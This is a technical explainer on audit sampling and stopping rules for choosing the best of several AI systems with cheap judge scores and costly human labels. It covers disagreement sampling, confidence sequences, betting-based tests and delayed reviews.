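The audit rules so far are designed to estimate one system's mean accurately. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better needs the difference between their means, and other labels are often more useful for estimating that difference. Suppose two assistants sort support tickets into categories and choose the same category on half of the tickets. On those tickets the judge's typical error is 0.5, and on the others it is 0.2. The Neyman rule would assign 71 of every 100 audits to tickets where the assistants agree. Those 71 labels would improve the estimate of each assistant's mean, but they would provide no evidence about which assistant is better, because both assistants get the same score on each of those tickets whatever the correct category is.

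### The paired residual difference

If two systems handle the same case, the evaluator can subtract one residual from the other:

D = (Y_1 − F_1) − (Y_2 − F_2).

This paired residual difference is the judge's error about the gap between the two outputs. It is zero when the judge scores both outputs too low by the same amount. If a single draw decides whether both outputs get their labels, the corrected difference is F_1 − F_2 + (A/π)D, and it is unbiased for the same reason as the corrected score. The earlier derivation of the best audit rule also carries over, with D in place of Y − F. The audit probability should be proportional to √v, where

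v = E[D² | everything known before the audit],

again with a floor and a ceiling of 1. Ao and colleagues give this rule in the November version of their paper.

The evaluator can't calculate v from each system's errors separately, because v also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose each system's residual has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.10, and the correlation between them is 0.8, perhaps because the judge is too harsh on both replies whenever the customer is angry. The variance of D is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.04. If the two systems were reviewed on separate cases, the variances would add up to 0.20.

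With plenty of cheap judge scores, reducing the standard error of the difference between two systems to 0.02 would take about 1,000 labels if each system's outputs are labeled on separate cases. If both systems are labeled on the same cases, it would take 200 labels when reviewers have to judge each output separately, and 100 when one label can score both.

The formula for v can mislead an evaluator who uses raw judge scores. If two systems give the same answer but the judge scores one 0.9 and the other 0.6, D is −0.3 whatever the label, and the rule will use audits on an error the evaluator can already see. Replacing both scores with the same prediction makes D zero, so no audit is needed.

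The paired rule still minimizes the variance of an estimate, which is not quite the same as finding the best system at the lowest cost. Ao and colleagues construct an example in which the judge's squared error on one system is 0.8 on half of its outputs and 0.2 on the other half. The cheapest way to rule out this system as the best is to review every output in the second half and six sevenths of the first, because labels from the second half provide most of the evidence against one of the possibilities. The best rule that never reviews a smaller share of outputs where the judge's error is larger costs 4% more. That loss is small, even though the example was constructed to produce one, but allocations aimed at the decision can differ from √v by much more on real data, as a test on MT-Bench below illustrates.

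### What each kind of human label can score

Whether one label can serve both systems depends on what the reviewer was asked.

| Human label | Example | What it can score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reference | The correct category of a ticket | Every system's output on that ticket |
| Judgment of one output | A rating of 0.7 for one reply | That reply only |
| Preference | Reply A is better than reply B | That pair only, and only relative to each other |

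A shared reference has to be independent of the systems under comparison. If a reviewer writes the reference after reading two of the systems' replies, it may resemble them and put a third system at a disadvantage. A preference label directly ranks two outputs but doesn't show whether both are good or both are useless. It also can't be used to score a third system's reply to the same ticket.

Ao and colleagues calculate how much sharing can save in a simple case with two systems. The human scores of the two systems are independent, the judge scores contain no useful information, and one label provides an amount of evidence h about each system it scores. Collecting one unit of evidence about each system then costs

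(2c_F + c_Y)/h with a shared reference, and 2(c_F + c_Y)/h with separate labels.

With a judge cost of 1 and a label cost of 20, this is 22/h against 42/h, a saving of 48%. The saving can't exceed one half for two systems, and it comes entirely from paying for the label once, because errors don't cancel when the scores are independent. For four systems, the figures are 24/h against 84/h, a saving of 71%.

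These percentages assume the evaluator needs equally strong evidence about every system, which is rarely true. In a three-system example from the same paper, with costs of 1 and 10, sharing lowers the cost by only 17% when the systems' scores are independent. One rival is much harder to rule out than the other, so most of the labels are needed only to rule out that one. The saving rises to 46% when the scores are correlated.

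Sharing saves more when there are many systems and labels are very expensive. Ao and colleagues simulated sets of 32 and 128 systems, each with one system better than the rest, and made a label cost 200 times as much as an evaluation. Sharing cut the average cost by 75% with 32 systems and by 87% with 128. The 87% is slightly too low, because 5% of the runs without sharing had not finished when the simulation ended. Running every system on every case did as well as a more elaborate plan that chose which systems to run.

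### Labeling only the disagreements

The clearest demonstration on real data is the November version's experiment with BANKING77, a public dataset of bank customers' queries, each labeled with its correct intent out of 77. Ao and colleagues ran four configurations on the same 385 queries, five per intent. The configurations paired each of two language models, Fable and Astra, with a direct prompt and with a prompt that asked for disambiguation.

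| Configuration | Accuracy | Correct out of 385 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, direct | 94.81% | 365 |
| Astra, disambiguation | 91.43% | 352 |
| Fable, disambiguation | 86.75% | 334 |
| Fable, direct | 85.97% | 331 |

All four configurations chose the same intent for 338 queries, so they were either all right or all wrong on each of these. The best configuration's lead of 13 queries over the runner-up must therefore come from the other 47.

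The evaluator starts without any labels and buys them one at a time, at 1 unit each. The 1,540 outputs themselves cost 15.4 units in total. The evaluator stops after establishing, with an error probability of at most 5%, that no other configuration is more than one percentage point better than the chosen one. Ao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next query and repeated each 400 times, revealing the labels in different random orders.

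| Method | Average number of labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling from all 385 queries | 222 | 237.5 |
| Uniform sampling from the 47 disagreements | 28 | 43.1 |
| Adaptive sampling | 24 | 39.4 |

Every run chose the direct Astra configuration, the only acceptable one at this tolerance. Sampling only the queries on which the configurations disagreed saved 82% of the total cost. The adaptive method saved a further 9% by also grouping the queries by the configurations' answers and confidence scores, and sampling from the group expected to narrow an undecided comparison the most. For instance, once both Fable configurations are ruled out, a query matters only if the two Astra configurations differ on it. Most of the gain came from comparing the answers with each other, which requires neither a judge nor an error model.

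Two smaller sets of 77 queries gave similar results. On one of them, the three methods needed 50, 6 and 5 labels at the same tolerance. On the other, where the tolerance was five points, the evaluator needed no labels. Two configurations can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of queries on which they disagree, so no labels are needed when that share is within the tolerance.

The 28 labels are enough to identify the best configuration but not enough to estimate its accuracy closely. Without labels for the 338 unanimous queries, its accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 88 percentage points wide. An evaluator who also has to report accuracy needs to label a separate random sample of those queries. The result also applies only to these 385 queries. To extend it to future customers, the evaluator would have to account for chance in which queries were included and for differences in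 how often real customers ask about each of the 77 intents.

Disagreement sampling is safe only if unanimous answers are certain to get the same score, whatever the label turns out to be. This is true for categories, multiple-choice answers and final numbers, but not always for free text. If two replies both offer a refund, a reviewer may still rate the first 0.9 and the second 0.4 because the second is rude or gives the wrong deadline. Equal judge scores don't guarantee equal human scores either, since the judge may have missed the difference. For free text, the evaluator can treat similarity as a sign that v is probably small and lower the audit probability, but should keep that probability above the floor.

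### When the labels are preferences

Reviewers of free text often say which of two replies they prefer, and it is harder to get by with fewer labels of this kind. In the November version, Ao and colleagues tested this on published human preferences from MT-Bench, with six older chatbots and 2,039 judgments that the evaluator could buy. The aim was to find a chatbot whose average result against the other five was within 0.05 of the best.

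| How the evaluator chose the next judgment | Judgments needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman rule, using judge scores | 1,527 | 1,539 |
| Earlier labels only | 1,217 | 1,217 |
| Lookahead, without judge scores | 1,133 | 1,133 |
| Lookahead, using judge scores | 1,087 | 1,098 |

The lookahead methods choose the judgment expected to narrow an undecided comparison the most. The Neyman rule used the judge scores to reduce estimation error and still needed 35% more judgments than lookahead without judge scores. This is the best evidence here that a good rule for estimation can be a poor one for selection. Adding the judge scores to lookahead reduced the cost by only 3%. Even the best method needed more than half of the available judgments, whereas on BANKING77 it needed labels for 6% of the queries. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the type of label explains only part of that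 contrast.

The evaluator also has to decide which systems to compare with each other. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, assume that one system beats every other more than half of the time. Any system that loses to some rival more than half of the time can then be ruled out, even if that rival isn't the best system. If system C loses to the best system 60% of the time but to system B 80% of the time, a comparison with B provides almost ten times as much evidence that C isn't the best. When systems cost different amounts to run, the evaluator should choose the rival that provides the most evidence per unit of cost. On Chatbot Arena data, a method based on this principle consistently cost less than the same method without the cost adjustment. These tests counted only the cost of running the systems, so the saving would be smaller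 if human time made up most of the cost.

### Choosing a model with few labels

The idea of sampling for a comparison is older than language-model judges. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the sampling rule that gives a statistical test of two models the best chance of detecting which one has the lower average loss. It selects each input with a probability proportional to

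√E[(loss of model 1 − loss of model 2 − Δ)²],

where Δ is the true difference in average loss. For right-or-wrong predictions, this expression equals |Δ| when the models agree and is close to 1 when they disagree. With a difference of 0.03, an input on which they agree therefore has about 3% of the chance of one on which they disagree. Even this small chance is there only because their estimator learns from the sample how common disagreements are. An evaluator who has both models' answers for the whole pool can simply count them.

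If nothing is known about the likely labels, the rule becomes uniform sampling of the disagreements, and the number of labels needed falls in proportion to the share of inputs on which the models disagree. For BANKING77, this predicts 222 × 47/385, or about 27 labels, and the experiment needed 28.

Sawade and colleagues tested their rule on spam filtering, object recognition and two regression tasks, repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. It saved 70 to 90% of the labels when there were two models, and 60 to 85% when there were five or thirteen. With two models, the full rule was hardly better than simpler versions that required no guess about the labels.

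Later methods choose among many models at once. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for classification tasks, CODA. It first treats the models' combined prediction as a provisional label and uses it to estimate which classes each model tends to confuse. It uses these estimates to calculate each model's probability of being the best. It then requests the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates and repeats.

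Kay and colleagues compared CODA with five other methods on 26 tasks. They scored each method by the accuracy lost by picking the wrong model, summed over the first 100 labels. CODA did best on 18 tasks. On more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

Their results also show that targeting the comparison isn't enough by itself. CODA beat random sampling on 22 of the 26 tasks, Active Testing on 16, and VMA on only 12, even though VMA targets the differences between models and Active Testing targets each model's error separately. VMA divides by its sampling probabilities, so with few labels a single large weight can change the ranking. Always labeling the input with the most disagreement also beat random sampling on only 12 tasks. That method takes a plain average over the inputs it picks, which can be biased. When dozens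 of models are compared, almost every input may divide some of them, so few inputs can be skipped.

CODA can also do much worse than random sampling. Its loss was 2.3 times as high on a dataset of online comments and 6.1 times as high on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. Both datasets have far more examples of one class than of the other, and CODA estimated them to be more balanced than they were. After 70 labels on CoLA, the model it selected gave the same answer to every question.

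*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to free text. Its method, Select-LLM, scores each question by how much the models' answers differ, weighting each pair of models by the product of their probabilities of being the best. Suppose models A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best and C has 10%. A question where A and C give the same answer and B's differs scores 0.25, while one where only C's differs scores 0.09. Select-LLM therefore sends the first question for a reference answer, scores each model by its similarity to that answer, and updates the probabilities.

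On 23 datasets with 156 models in all, Select-LLM needed 15 to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to identify the best model in every one of 1,000 test sets. But an evaluator can't tell when enough labels have been collected, and the method has no stopping rule. An evaluator who stops early may choose a much worse model. On the arithmetic dataset GSM8K, when Select-LLM was picking the best model 70% of the time, its choice was at least 14% worse than the best in one test set out of twenty. With the same number of labels, the figure for the other methods was 2 to 3%. Durmazkeser and colleagues also assume reliable reference answers, and they did not test the method with human ratings or LLM judges.

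*AgentSSL* (2026), an independent comparison, was less favorable to these methods. It tested CODA, VMA, Active Testing and another selection method with at most 25 labels per task. All four chose far better models than methods that used no labels, but so did random sampling. Random sampling also had the best average result on one of the three groups of tasks. An evaluator with a few systems and categorical answers can expect to avoid a lot of human review by skipping cases where all the systems agree. The evidence for more elaborate selection is weaker, so random sampling among the disagreements is a sensible default.

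### Best overall and best for each kind of input

So far "better" has meant a higher average over all cases. A company that can send different requests to different systems may instead want the best system for each kind of request. In the following example, refund requests make up 80% of the cases.

| | Refund requests | Technical questions | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
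| System 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Refunds to system 1, technical questions to system 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

System 1 is the best single choice, but using both systems is better. Finding out which system is better at each kind of request also takes fewer labels than finding out which is better overall. If the two systems' scores differ on about a fifth of the cases, getting the standard error down to half the gap between the systems takes roughly 320 labeled cases for refunds and 36 for technical questions. The overall comparison takes 8,000 because the overall gap is only 0.01.

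The advantage disappears when there are many small groups. Twenty groups with a gap of 0.05 each would require 6,400 labeled cases, or 320 per group. If one of those groups makes up 1% of the traffic, a uniform sample would need 32,000 cases to include 320 from it. That group hardly affects the overall average, since an error of 0.2 in its estimated gap changes the overall gap by only 0.002. The BANKING77 labels could not have been used to determine which system was better on each intent, because there were only five queries per intent and at least 30 of the 77 intents had no disagreements.

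An evaluator who wants both answers can sample the groups separately. In the November version, Ao and colleagues estimate each system's mean within each group, then average those estimates, weighting each group by its share of real traffic. The evaluator fixes these weights in advance, so rare groups can get far more labels than their share of traffic without distorting the overall average. Ao and colleagues also recommend a minimum audit rate within every group.

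## When the evidence is enough to name a winner

An evaluator who buys labels one at a time can look at the results after each label and stop as soon as one system is clearly ahead. This saves money on easy comparisons, but a lead has to meet a stricter standard than in an evaluation with a fixed number of labels.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

An ordinary 95% interval for the difference between two systems misses the true difference 5% of the time if the evaluator calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking repeatedly raises the chance that at least one interval misses. Suppose two systems are equally good, their scores are normally distributed, and the evaluator stops at the first interval that excludes zero. The table gives the chance of wrongly declaring a winner when the checks are equally spaced.

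| Number of checks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published error rates for repeated checks. If checking continues without limit, it is certain to name a false winner eventually. When one system is very slightly better, about half of the false winners are the worse system, so making fifty checks instead of one raises the chance of choosing the worse system from 2.5% to about 16%.

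### Confidence sequences and the separation rule

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on, one for each sample size, with

P(θ lies in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

Ordinary confidence intervals guarantee coverage at each sample size n separately, but not at all sample sizes together. Gao and colleagues note that a confidence sequence covers every n at once, so its guarantee still holds whenever the evaluator decides to stop.

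With one confidence sequence per system, the evaluator can use the separation rule, which is to stop when the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. All the intervals contain their true means at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, when the evaluator stops, the leader's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is above every rival's upper bound and therefore above every rival's true mean. The chance of naming the wrong system is thus at most δ.

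If the two best systems are exactly tied, the rule will almost never stop. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a tolerance ε in advance and stopping once no rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by more than ε. The BANKING77 experiment used a tolerance of one percentage point. If the money runs out first, the evidence supports only a list of the systems that could still be best.

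### An interval that depends on the audit floor

In the November version of their paper, Ao and colleagues build each system's interval from two confidence sequences, one for its mean judge score and one for its mean residual. Both use the same formula for the half-width after n evaluations:

half-width = √(2U × ln(2/(αw))) / n.

U is an upper limit on the accumulated variance, rounded up to a power of two, 2^j. A new stage of the evaluation begins each time U doubles, and w = 0.608/(j + 1)² is the share of the permitted error given to that stage. The remaining inputs come from three steps.

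1. A judge score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The limit for the judge part is n/4 before rounding.
2. The weighted residual, (A/π)(Y − F), lies between −1/π_min and 1/π_min, where π_min is the audit floor. Its variance is at most 1/π_min², so the limit for the residual part is n/π_min².
3. With K systems there are 2K confidence sequences. Each gets an error probability of α = δ/(2K), so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

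With four systems, δ = 0.05, a floor of 10% and 10,000 evaluations of one system, α is 0.00625. The residual has a variance limit of 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000, which rounds up to 2^20, and its half-width is 5,090/10,000 = 0.51. The judge part adds 0.03, making the interval ±0.54, which rules out very little for a number between 0 and 1. The paper also gives a version with one sequence for the whole corrected score, but the half-width is still 0.49.

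Certifying a gap of 0.1 requires much narrower intervals. If both systems' estimates are as wrong as their intervals allow, each half-width must be below 0.025, which takes about 5.0 million evaluations per system. If the estimates equal the true means, a half-width of 0.05 is narrow enough, which takes 1.25 million. Even then, an audit rate of 10% means 125,000 human labels per system, which cost $2 million at $16 each.

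A rough normal approximation gives a very different answer. If human labels have a variance of 0.25, the judge's mean squared error is 0.10 and every output has a 10% chance of being audited, the corrected score has a variance of 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.10/0.1 = 1.15. In a single planned check that allows for three rivals, an observed lead of 0.1 becomes significant at about 1,040 evaluations per system. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.1 requires about 2,030.

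The 1.25 million evaluations are 1,200 times the 1,040, mostly because of the variance. The interval has to allow for a variance of 100 when the actual variance is 1.15, which multiplies the number of evaluations by 87. Protecting against repeated checks and dividing δ among eight sequences multiply it by about 5.7, and comparing two separate intervals instead of estimating the difference doubles it. The judge part and the rounding account for the rest.

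The simulation in the November version is consistent with this arithmetic. Four systems had true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, and the floor was 5%. After 2,000 rounds, none of the 1,000 runs had stopped, and the average interval was still 11 times as wide as the whole scale. The estimates were already useful by then, though. The system they ranked first was on average only 0.013 worse than the best one, compared with 0.069 after 100 rounds.

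As with the March version's interval, better targeting does not narrow this one, and neither does doubling the audit rate. Using the judge can even increase the number of labels needed. For a half-width of 0.05, the same kind of interval requires about 2,050 labels per system with human labels alone, compared with 125,000 when the judge scores everything and the floor is 10%.

### What stopped the March runs

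The March version by Ao and colleagues states the same separation rule and a similar interval, but its results are hard to reconcile with that rule. In the simulation that produced the saving of about 48%, the gap was 0.1, and the average cost was 1,552 units with uniform auditing and 809 with the Neyman rule. At an audit rate of 10%, 1,552 units cover about 500 evaluations. Even if all 500 had gone to one system, the half-width given by the paper's formula would have been about 2. Separating the systems under the rule would have taken about a million evaluations of each.

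In another test, two systems were 0.93 apart, and all 20 runs at a 10% audit rate stopped after an average of 183 evaluations. At that point the stated half-width would have been more than 4, much wider than the gap between the systems. Ao and colleagues describe no other stopping rule in the sections on the experiments, but they say variance-adaptive bounds can shorten an evaluation in practice, so their code may have used one.

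The costs in the simulation also fit a different explanation. In the same set-up, a policy that audited everything cost 10,500 units, which is exactly 500 evaluations at 21 units each. If every run had 500 evaluations, the costs of 1,552 and 809 would correspond to audit rates of 10.5% and 3.1%. The Neyman policy's saving would then come from buying fewer labels and wouldn't show that it could name a winner sooner. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the lengths of these runs.

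Two of the tests on real data capped each run at 200 evaluations. On MT-Bench, with six systems, none of the 40 runs met the stopping rule, and the leader at the cap was correct in 32% of them. On support tickets, all 40 runs chose the right configuration. The paper attributes this to confidence sequences that separated the systems, but it doesn't report how many runs stopped before the cap. The stated half-width of those sequences would have been above 3 even if one configuration had received all 200 evaluations. The 40 correct choices are evidence that the estimates were good enough for a gap of 0.17, but they don't show that the evaluator could have certified the winner.

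The March version also includes a coverage test, in which 98.8% of 1,000 sequences contained the true mean throughout, against a target of 95%. The test used plain yes/no observations, with no judge or audits, so it doesn't check the interval for the corrected score.

### Betting against a tie

A confidence sequence can adapt to the actual variance even when it isn't known in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a method that does this for bounded data using imaginary bets.

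To test whether a system's mean could be μ, the evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each corrected score X arrives, the evaluator chooses a stake λ, using past data only. The score then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(X − μ).

If the mean is μ, this factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, as long as the wealth can never be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the evaluator can reject μ if the wealth reaches 20, and the error probability is at most 5% however often they have looked. Playing the game for every possible μ at once and keeping the values not yet rejected gives a confidence sequence.

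The stake λ determines how fast the evidence accumulates. If the true mean is μ + d and the score has variance σ², the logarithm of the wealth grows by roughly λd − λ²σ²/2 per score. The best stake is d/σ², which gives growth of d²/(2σ²). Reducing the actual variance, through better targeting or otherwise, therefore lets the test stop sooner. The audit floor matters only because it limits the stake. A lower floor allows more extreme scores, so the stake must be smaller to keep a very negative score from pushing the wealth below zero.

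To choose a system, the evaluator can bet directly on the difference between two systems' corrected scores, with μ = 0. If the wealth grows, that is evidence that the first system is better, and the evaluator eliminates the second when the wealth reaches (K − 1)/δ. The factor K − 1 is there because the best system has K − 1 rivals, and the evaluator could wrongly eliminate it in a comparison with any of them. For four systems and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 60.

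In the example with a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1.15 per system, the variance of the difference is 2.3 if the errors are unrelated. The best stake is 0.1/2.3 = 0.043, just below the limit of 1/19 (0.053) that a 10% floor imposes. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.0022 per pair of outputs and has to reach ln 60 = 4.1, which takes about 1,900 evaluations per system. Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, an evaluator might instead divide the starting wealth equally among twelve stakes (1/32, 1/64 and so on), which takes about 3,300 evaluations per system.

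With 3,300 evaluations per system, an audit rate of 10% requires about 330 human labels for each. Using the same bets with human labels alone would require about 700, so the judge is useful again. If targeted audits cut the audit term by 13%, as in the two-segment example, the number of evaluations would fall by about 11%, but it would not fall under the floor-based interval.

Ao and colleagues test bets of this kind in the November version, on three systems in 90 simulated settings with 1,000 runs each. All 90,000 runs stopped within 1.5 million rounds, and one ended with the wrong system named as the winner. The average cost was 221,201 units. With separate confidence sequences for the three systems, the average cost was 1,152,425 units and 627 runs did not finish. Costs were high because many of the settings had very small gaps. The evaluator bought a label in every round, so the audit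 floor had no effect in this test. The fivefold difference in cost therefore comes from how the labels were turned into evidence.

These guarantees hold even if the judge is inaccurate, but they require bounded scores, correctly recorded audit probabilities, and outputs sampled at random from a pool that doesn't change.

### Other intervals that use the variance

Most of the advantage that Gao and colleagues' method showed in their simulation came from its interval, which is also based on betting. Besides the weighted labels, the interval uses the quantity (A/π − 1)h, where h is something known before the audit, such as the predicted label. This quantity averages zero whatever the labels are, so adding a multiple of it creates no bias. In a given sample, it shows whether the draws picked too many outputs with high predictions. The method uses earlier audits to estimate which multiple reduces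 the variance most, and the interval stays valid at every sample size.

On Chatbot Arena, this interval needed about 870 labels to reach ±0.05. The floor-based formula with a 5% floor would still give about ±1 for a single system after all 10,000 contests.

Sfyraki and Wang prove a bound whose main term depends on the accumulated variance. The range of the scores appears only in a separate term that matters mostly in short evaluations. The bound is less practical as a stopping rule because it contains the true variance, which the evaluator doesn't know, and the total number of outputs, which has to be fixed in advance. Their running estimate also starts at zero and reaches its full size only at the end, so halfway through, the bound still includes half of the mean being estimated.

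Asymptotic confidence sequences put an estimated variance into a formula that would be exact for normal data, with limits wide enough for repeated checks. They are easy to calculate and nearly as narrow as ordinary intervals, but their guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. Stopping early is therefore risky, especially if no reviewer has yet seen one of the judge's confident mistakes, so an evaluator should collect a good number of labels before the first check. The audit rule also matters because one prediction-powered version, as Gao and colleagues point out, assumes that the labels were not selected adaptively. Other versions allow adaptive designs.

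The next table compares half-widths for one of four systems after 10,000 evaluations, with a variance of 1.15, a 10% floor and an overall δ of 0.05.

| Interval | Half-width | Valid under repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.027 | No |
| Asymptotic sequence, tuned for this sample size | 0.038 | Approximately |
| Betting, twelve stakes in each direction | about 0.042 | Yes |
| Accumulated-variance bound | 0.11 | Yes, if the variance is known |
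| Floor-based sequence | 0.54 | Yes |

Betting is thus about 1.6 times as wide as an interval that allows only one check, and the floor-based sequence about 20 times.

If only a fixed set of stored cases matters and each label marks an answer as right or wrong, an evaluator who samples the cases uniformly can use a simpler exact method. For BANKING77, Ao and colleagues consider every possible total number of correct answers in a group of cases. They keep a total if, under it, the observed number of correct answers among the n labels so far has a probability of at least α/(n + 1). Suppose a system gets the first 10 right in a group of 47 and α is 0.05. The method then rules out any total below 30. A 95% lower limit meant for a single check would be 37, which is seven cases higher because it doesn't allow for repeated checking. The method keeps only the true total once every case has a label.

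### Choosing the audit floor

With the floor-based interval, a higher floor is always better. The cost bound in the March version is proportional to

(1/4 + 1/π_min²) × (c_F + ρ·c_Y).

If the evaluator audits each output with probability equal to the floor and a label costs 20 times as much as a judge score, this product is 301 at a floor of 10%, 47 at 50% and 26 at 100%. The bound is therefore lowest when people review every output, even though the judge is meant to reduce human review.

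A low floor does much less harm with betting. The table keeps the gap at 0.1, the average audit rate at 10% and the variance at 1.15, and assumes the best stake each floor allows.

| Audit floor | Largest stake | Evaluations per system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/19 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 1/39 | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1/99 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 1/199 | 8,600 |

The limit on the stake matters most for large gaps, which need few evaluations anyway. If the gap is 0.02, the best stake is so small that a 2% floor adds no evaluations and a 1% floor adds about a fifth to the roughly 47,000 needed.

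A low floor is more dangerous when the evaluator has misjudged where the judge errs. The earlier mistake about 5% of the outputs, which added 2.5 to the audit term, would raise the variance here from 1.15 to more than 3, roughly tripling the number of evaluations needed. With betting, such a mistake delays the decision but cannot push the error probability above δ, because the limit on the stake allows for the most extreme score. Ordinary and asymptotic intervals lack this protection, so a low floor can lead an evaluator who uses them to name the wrong system.

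A high floor also leaves less room for targeting. At an audit rate of 10%, a 5% floor is a reasonable compromise. It leaves half of the audits available for targeting and adds about a fifth to the number of evaluations needed to name a winner when the gap is 0.1. For gaps below about 0.06, it adds none. The evaluator may change the floor during the evaluation but must set both the floor and the stake before seeing the next output.

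## When human labels are late, noisy or biased

The stopping rules above treat every human label as correct and immediately available. But reviewers take hours or days, disagree with each other, and miss some of the same mistakes as the judge.

### Labels that have not come back

While an output is with a reviewer, the evaluator has its judge score but not its residual. Leaving these outputs out of the average is safe only if the waiting time is unrelated to the label. Suppose the evaluator sends one output for review every hour, 70% of the outputs are good, and a reviewer needs one hour to approve a good output but five to document a failure. After 20 hours, about 13.3 of the 14 good outputs have come back but only 4.5 of the 6 failures, so the pass rate among the returned outputs is about 75% instead of 70%.

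In both the March and November versions of their paper, Ao and colleagues keep the pending outputs in the count, set their corrections to zero for now, and allow for the worst. A missing weighted residual can be at most 1/π_min in either direction, where π_min is the audit floor. The half-width of the interval therefore grows by

(pending audits) / (π_min × evaluations).

With a floor of 10% and 1,000 evaluations of the system, 20 pending audits add 20/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.2, twice the gap of 0.1 in the earlier examples. After 10,000 evaluations, the same 20 audits would add only 0.02. The guarantee holds even if failures take longer to review.

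An evaluator can tighten this allowance because the judge score F and audit probability π of each pending output are already recorded. Each pending output's missing term must lie between −F/π and (1 − F)/π. If all 20 pending outputs had an audit probability of 0.25, the unknown part of the average would span 0.08 instead of 0.4. Waiting for the 20 reviews before deciding removes the unknown part.

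In the March version, Ao and colleagues prove that if every review returns within a fixed number of rounds, the decision comes at most that many rounds late. Their proof works if the evaluator rechecks the data as they stood at the earlier stopping point once those labels are complete. An evaluator who checks only the latest data may wait longer, because newer audits will still be pending. They also note in the March version that delays don't change the cost of a given set of audits. In the November version, they point out that an evaluator who keeps testing while waiting will pay for more evaluations and audits.

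The March version tests delays on the pair of systems 0.93 apart described earlier. All 60 runs chose the better one.

| Delay between request and label | Median extra rounds | 95th percentile | Runs whose intervals always held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 rounds, all equally likely | 0 | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| 2.3 rounds on average, memoryless | 1 | 4 | 19 of 20 |
| Usually short, occasionally up to 50 | 3 | 12 | 19 of 20 |

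The gap was so large that an evaluator who ignored the pending audits would have chosen the same system, so the correct choices don't test the allowance for pending audits. The target for the last column was 90%, but 19 out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate below 80%. Most importantly, the delays came from a fixed distribution and did not get longer when the evaluator requested more audits. A close comparison can take thousands of labels, and then the main question is whether the reviewers can keep up.

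### When more audits slow the decision

In *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, the median wait for review ranged from 6.0 to 12.0 days, depending on how the problem was disclosed and whether the advisory was associated with AI. Waits on one of the two disclosure routes grew during 2026, possibly because coding agents produce changes faster than maintainers can check them.

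In the November version, Ao and colleagues simulate an evaluation with such a queue. The four systems from the earlier 2,000-round simulation, with means between 0.50 and 0.70, take turns producing outputs. A review takes 1 unit of time for a success and 5 for a failure, or 2.6 on average. The evaluator stops when it finds a system within 0.05 of the best, or gives up after 20,000 outputs. The table shows how many of 200 runs found such a system. The number in brackets is the work arriving per reviewer. When it is above 1, the queue keeps growing.

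| Outputs per unit of time | Reviewers | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 (0.62) | 199 (1.09) | 133 (1.56) |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 (0.31) | 200 (0.55) | 200 (0.78) |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 (1.14) | 16 (2.00) | 0 (2.86) |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 (0.57) | 200 (1.00) | 169 (1.43) |

With enough reviewers, auditing more than 40% of outputs helps. With one reviewer and the faster stream of outputs, auditing everything never led to a decision, and about 13,000 reviews were still pending at the end. The evaluator in this study can use a system's outputs only up to the first one with a pending review. One reviewer can finish about 7,000 reviews before the cap, which covers about 7,000 outputs under full auditing and about 17,500 at an audit rate of 40%.

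The contrast would probably be much smaller with better-tuned intervals. The intervals are built from bets, and all three audit rules use the same small stakes. With such small stakes, an interval's width depends mainly on the number of outputs and hardly on how many have labels. Full auditing therefore took about 12,200 reviews even when two reviewers kept pace. A stake about five times as large would reduce this to roughly 4,300, which a single reviewer could finish in time. The zero in the table therefore overstates the danger of a growing backlog, though the danger is real.

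A fixed audit rate also wastes reviewers' time when the workload varies. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem for social networks in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms often send a post to a person if its predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This creates a backlog at busy times and leaves reviewers idle at quiet times, when they could be catching the algorithm's mistakes.

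For each post, Lykouris and Weng instead compare the expected harm of leaving the decision to the algorithm with the delay that one more review would cause for later posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post goes to a reviewer only if that harm, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay. They prove that the rule's average loss, relative to the best the available reviewers could achieve, grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. If the platform uses only the algorithm or sends everything to people, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

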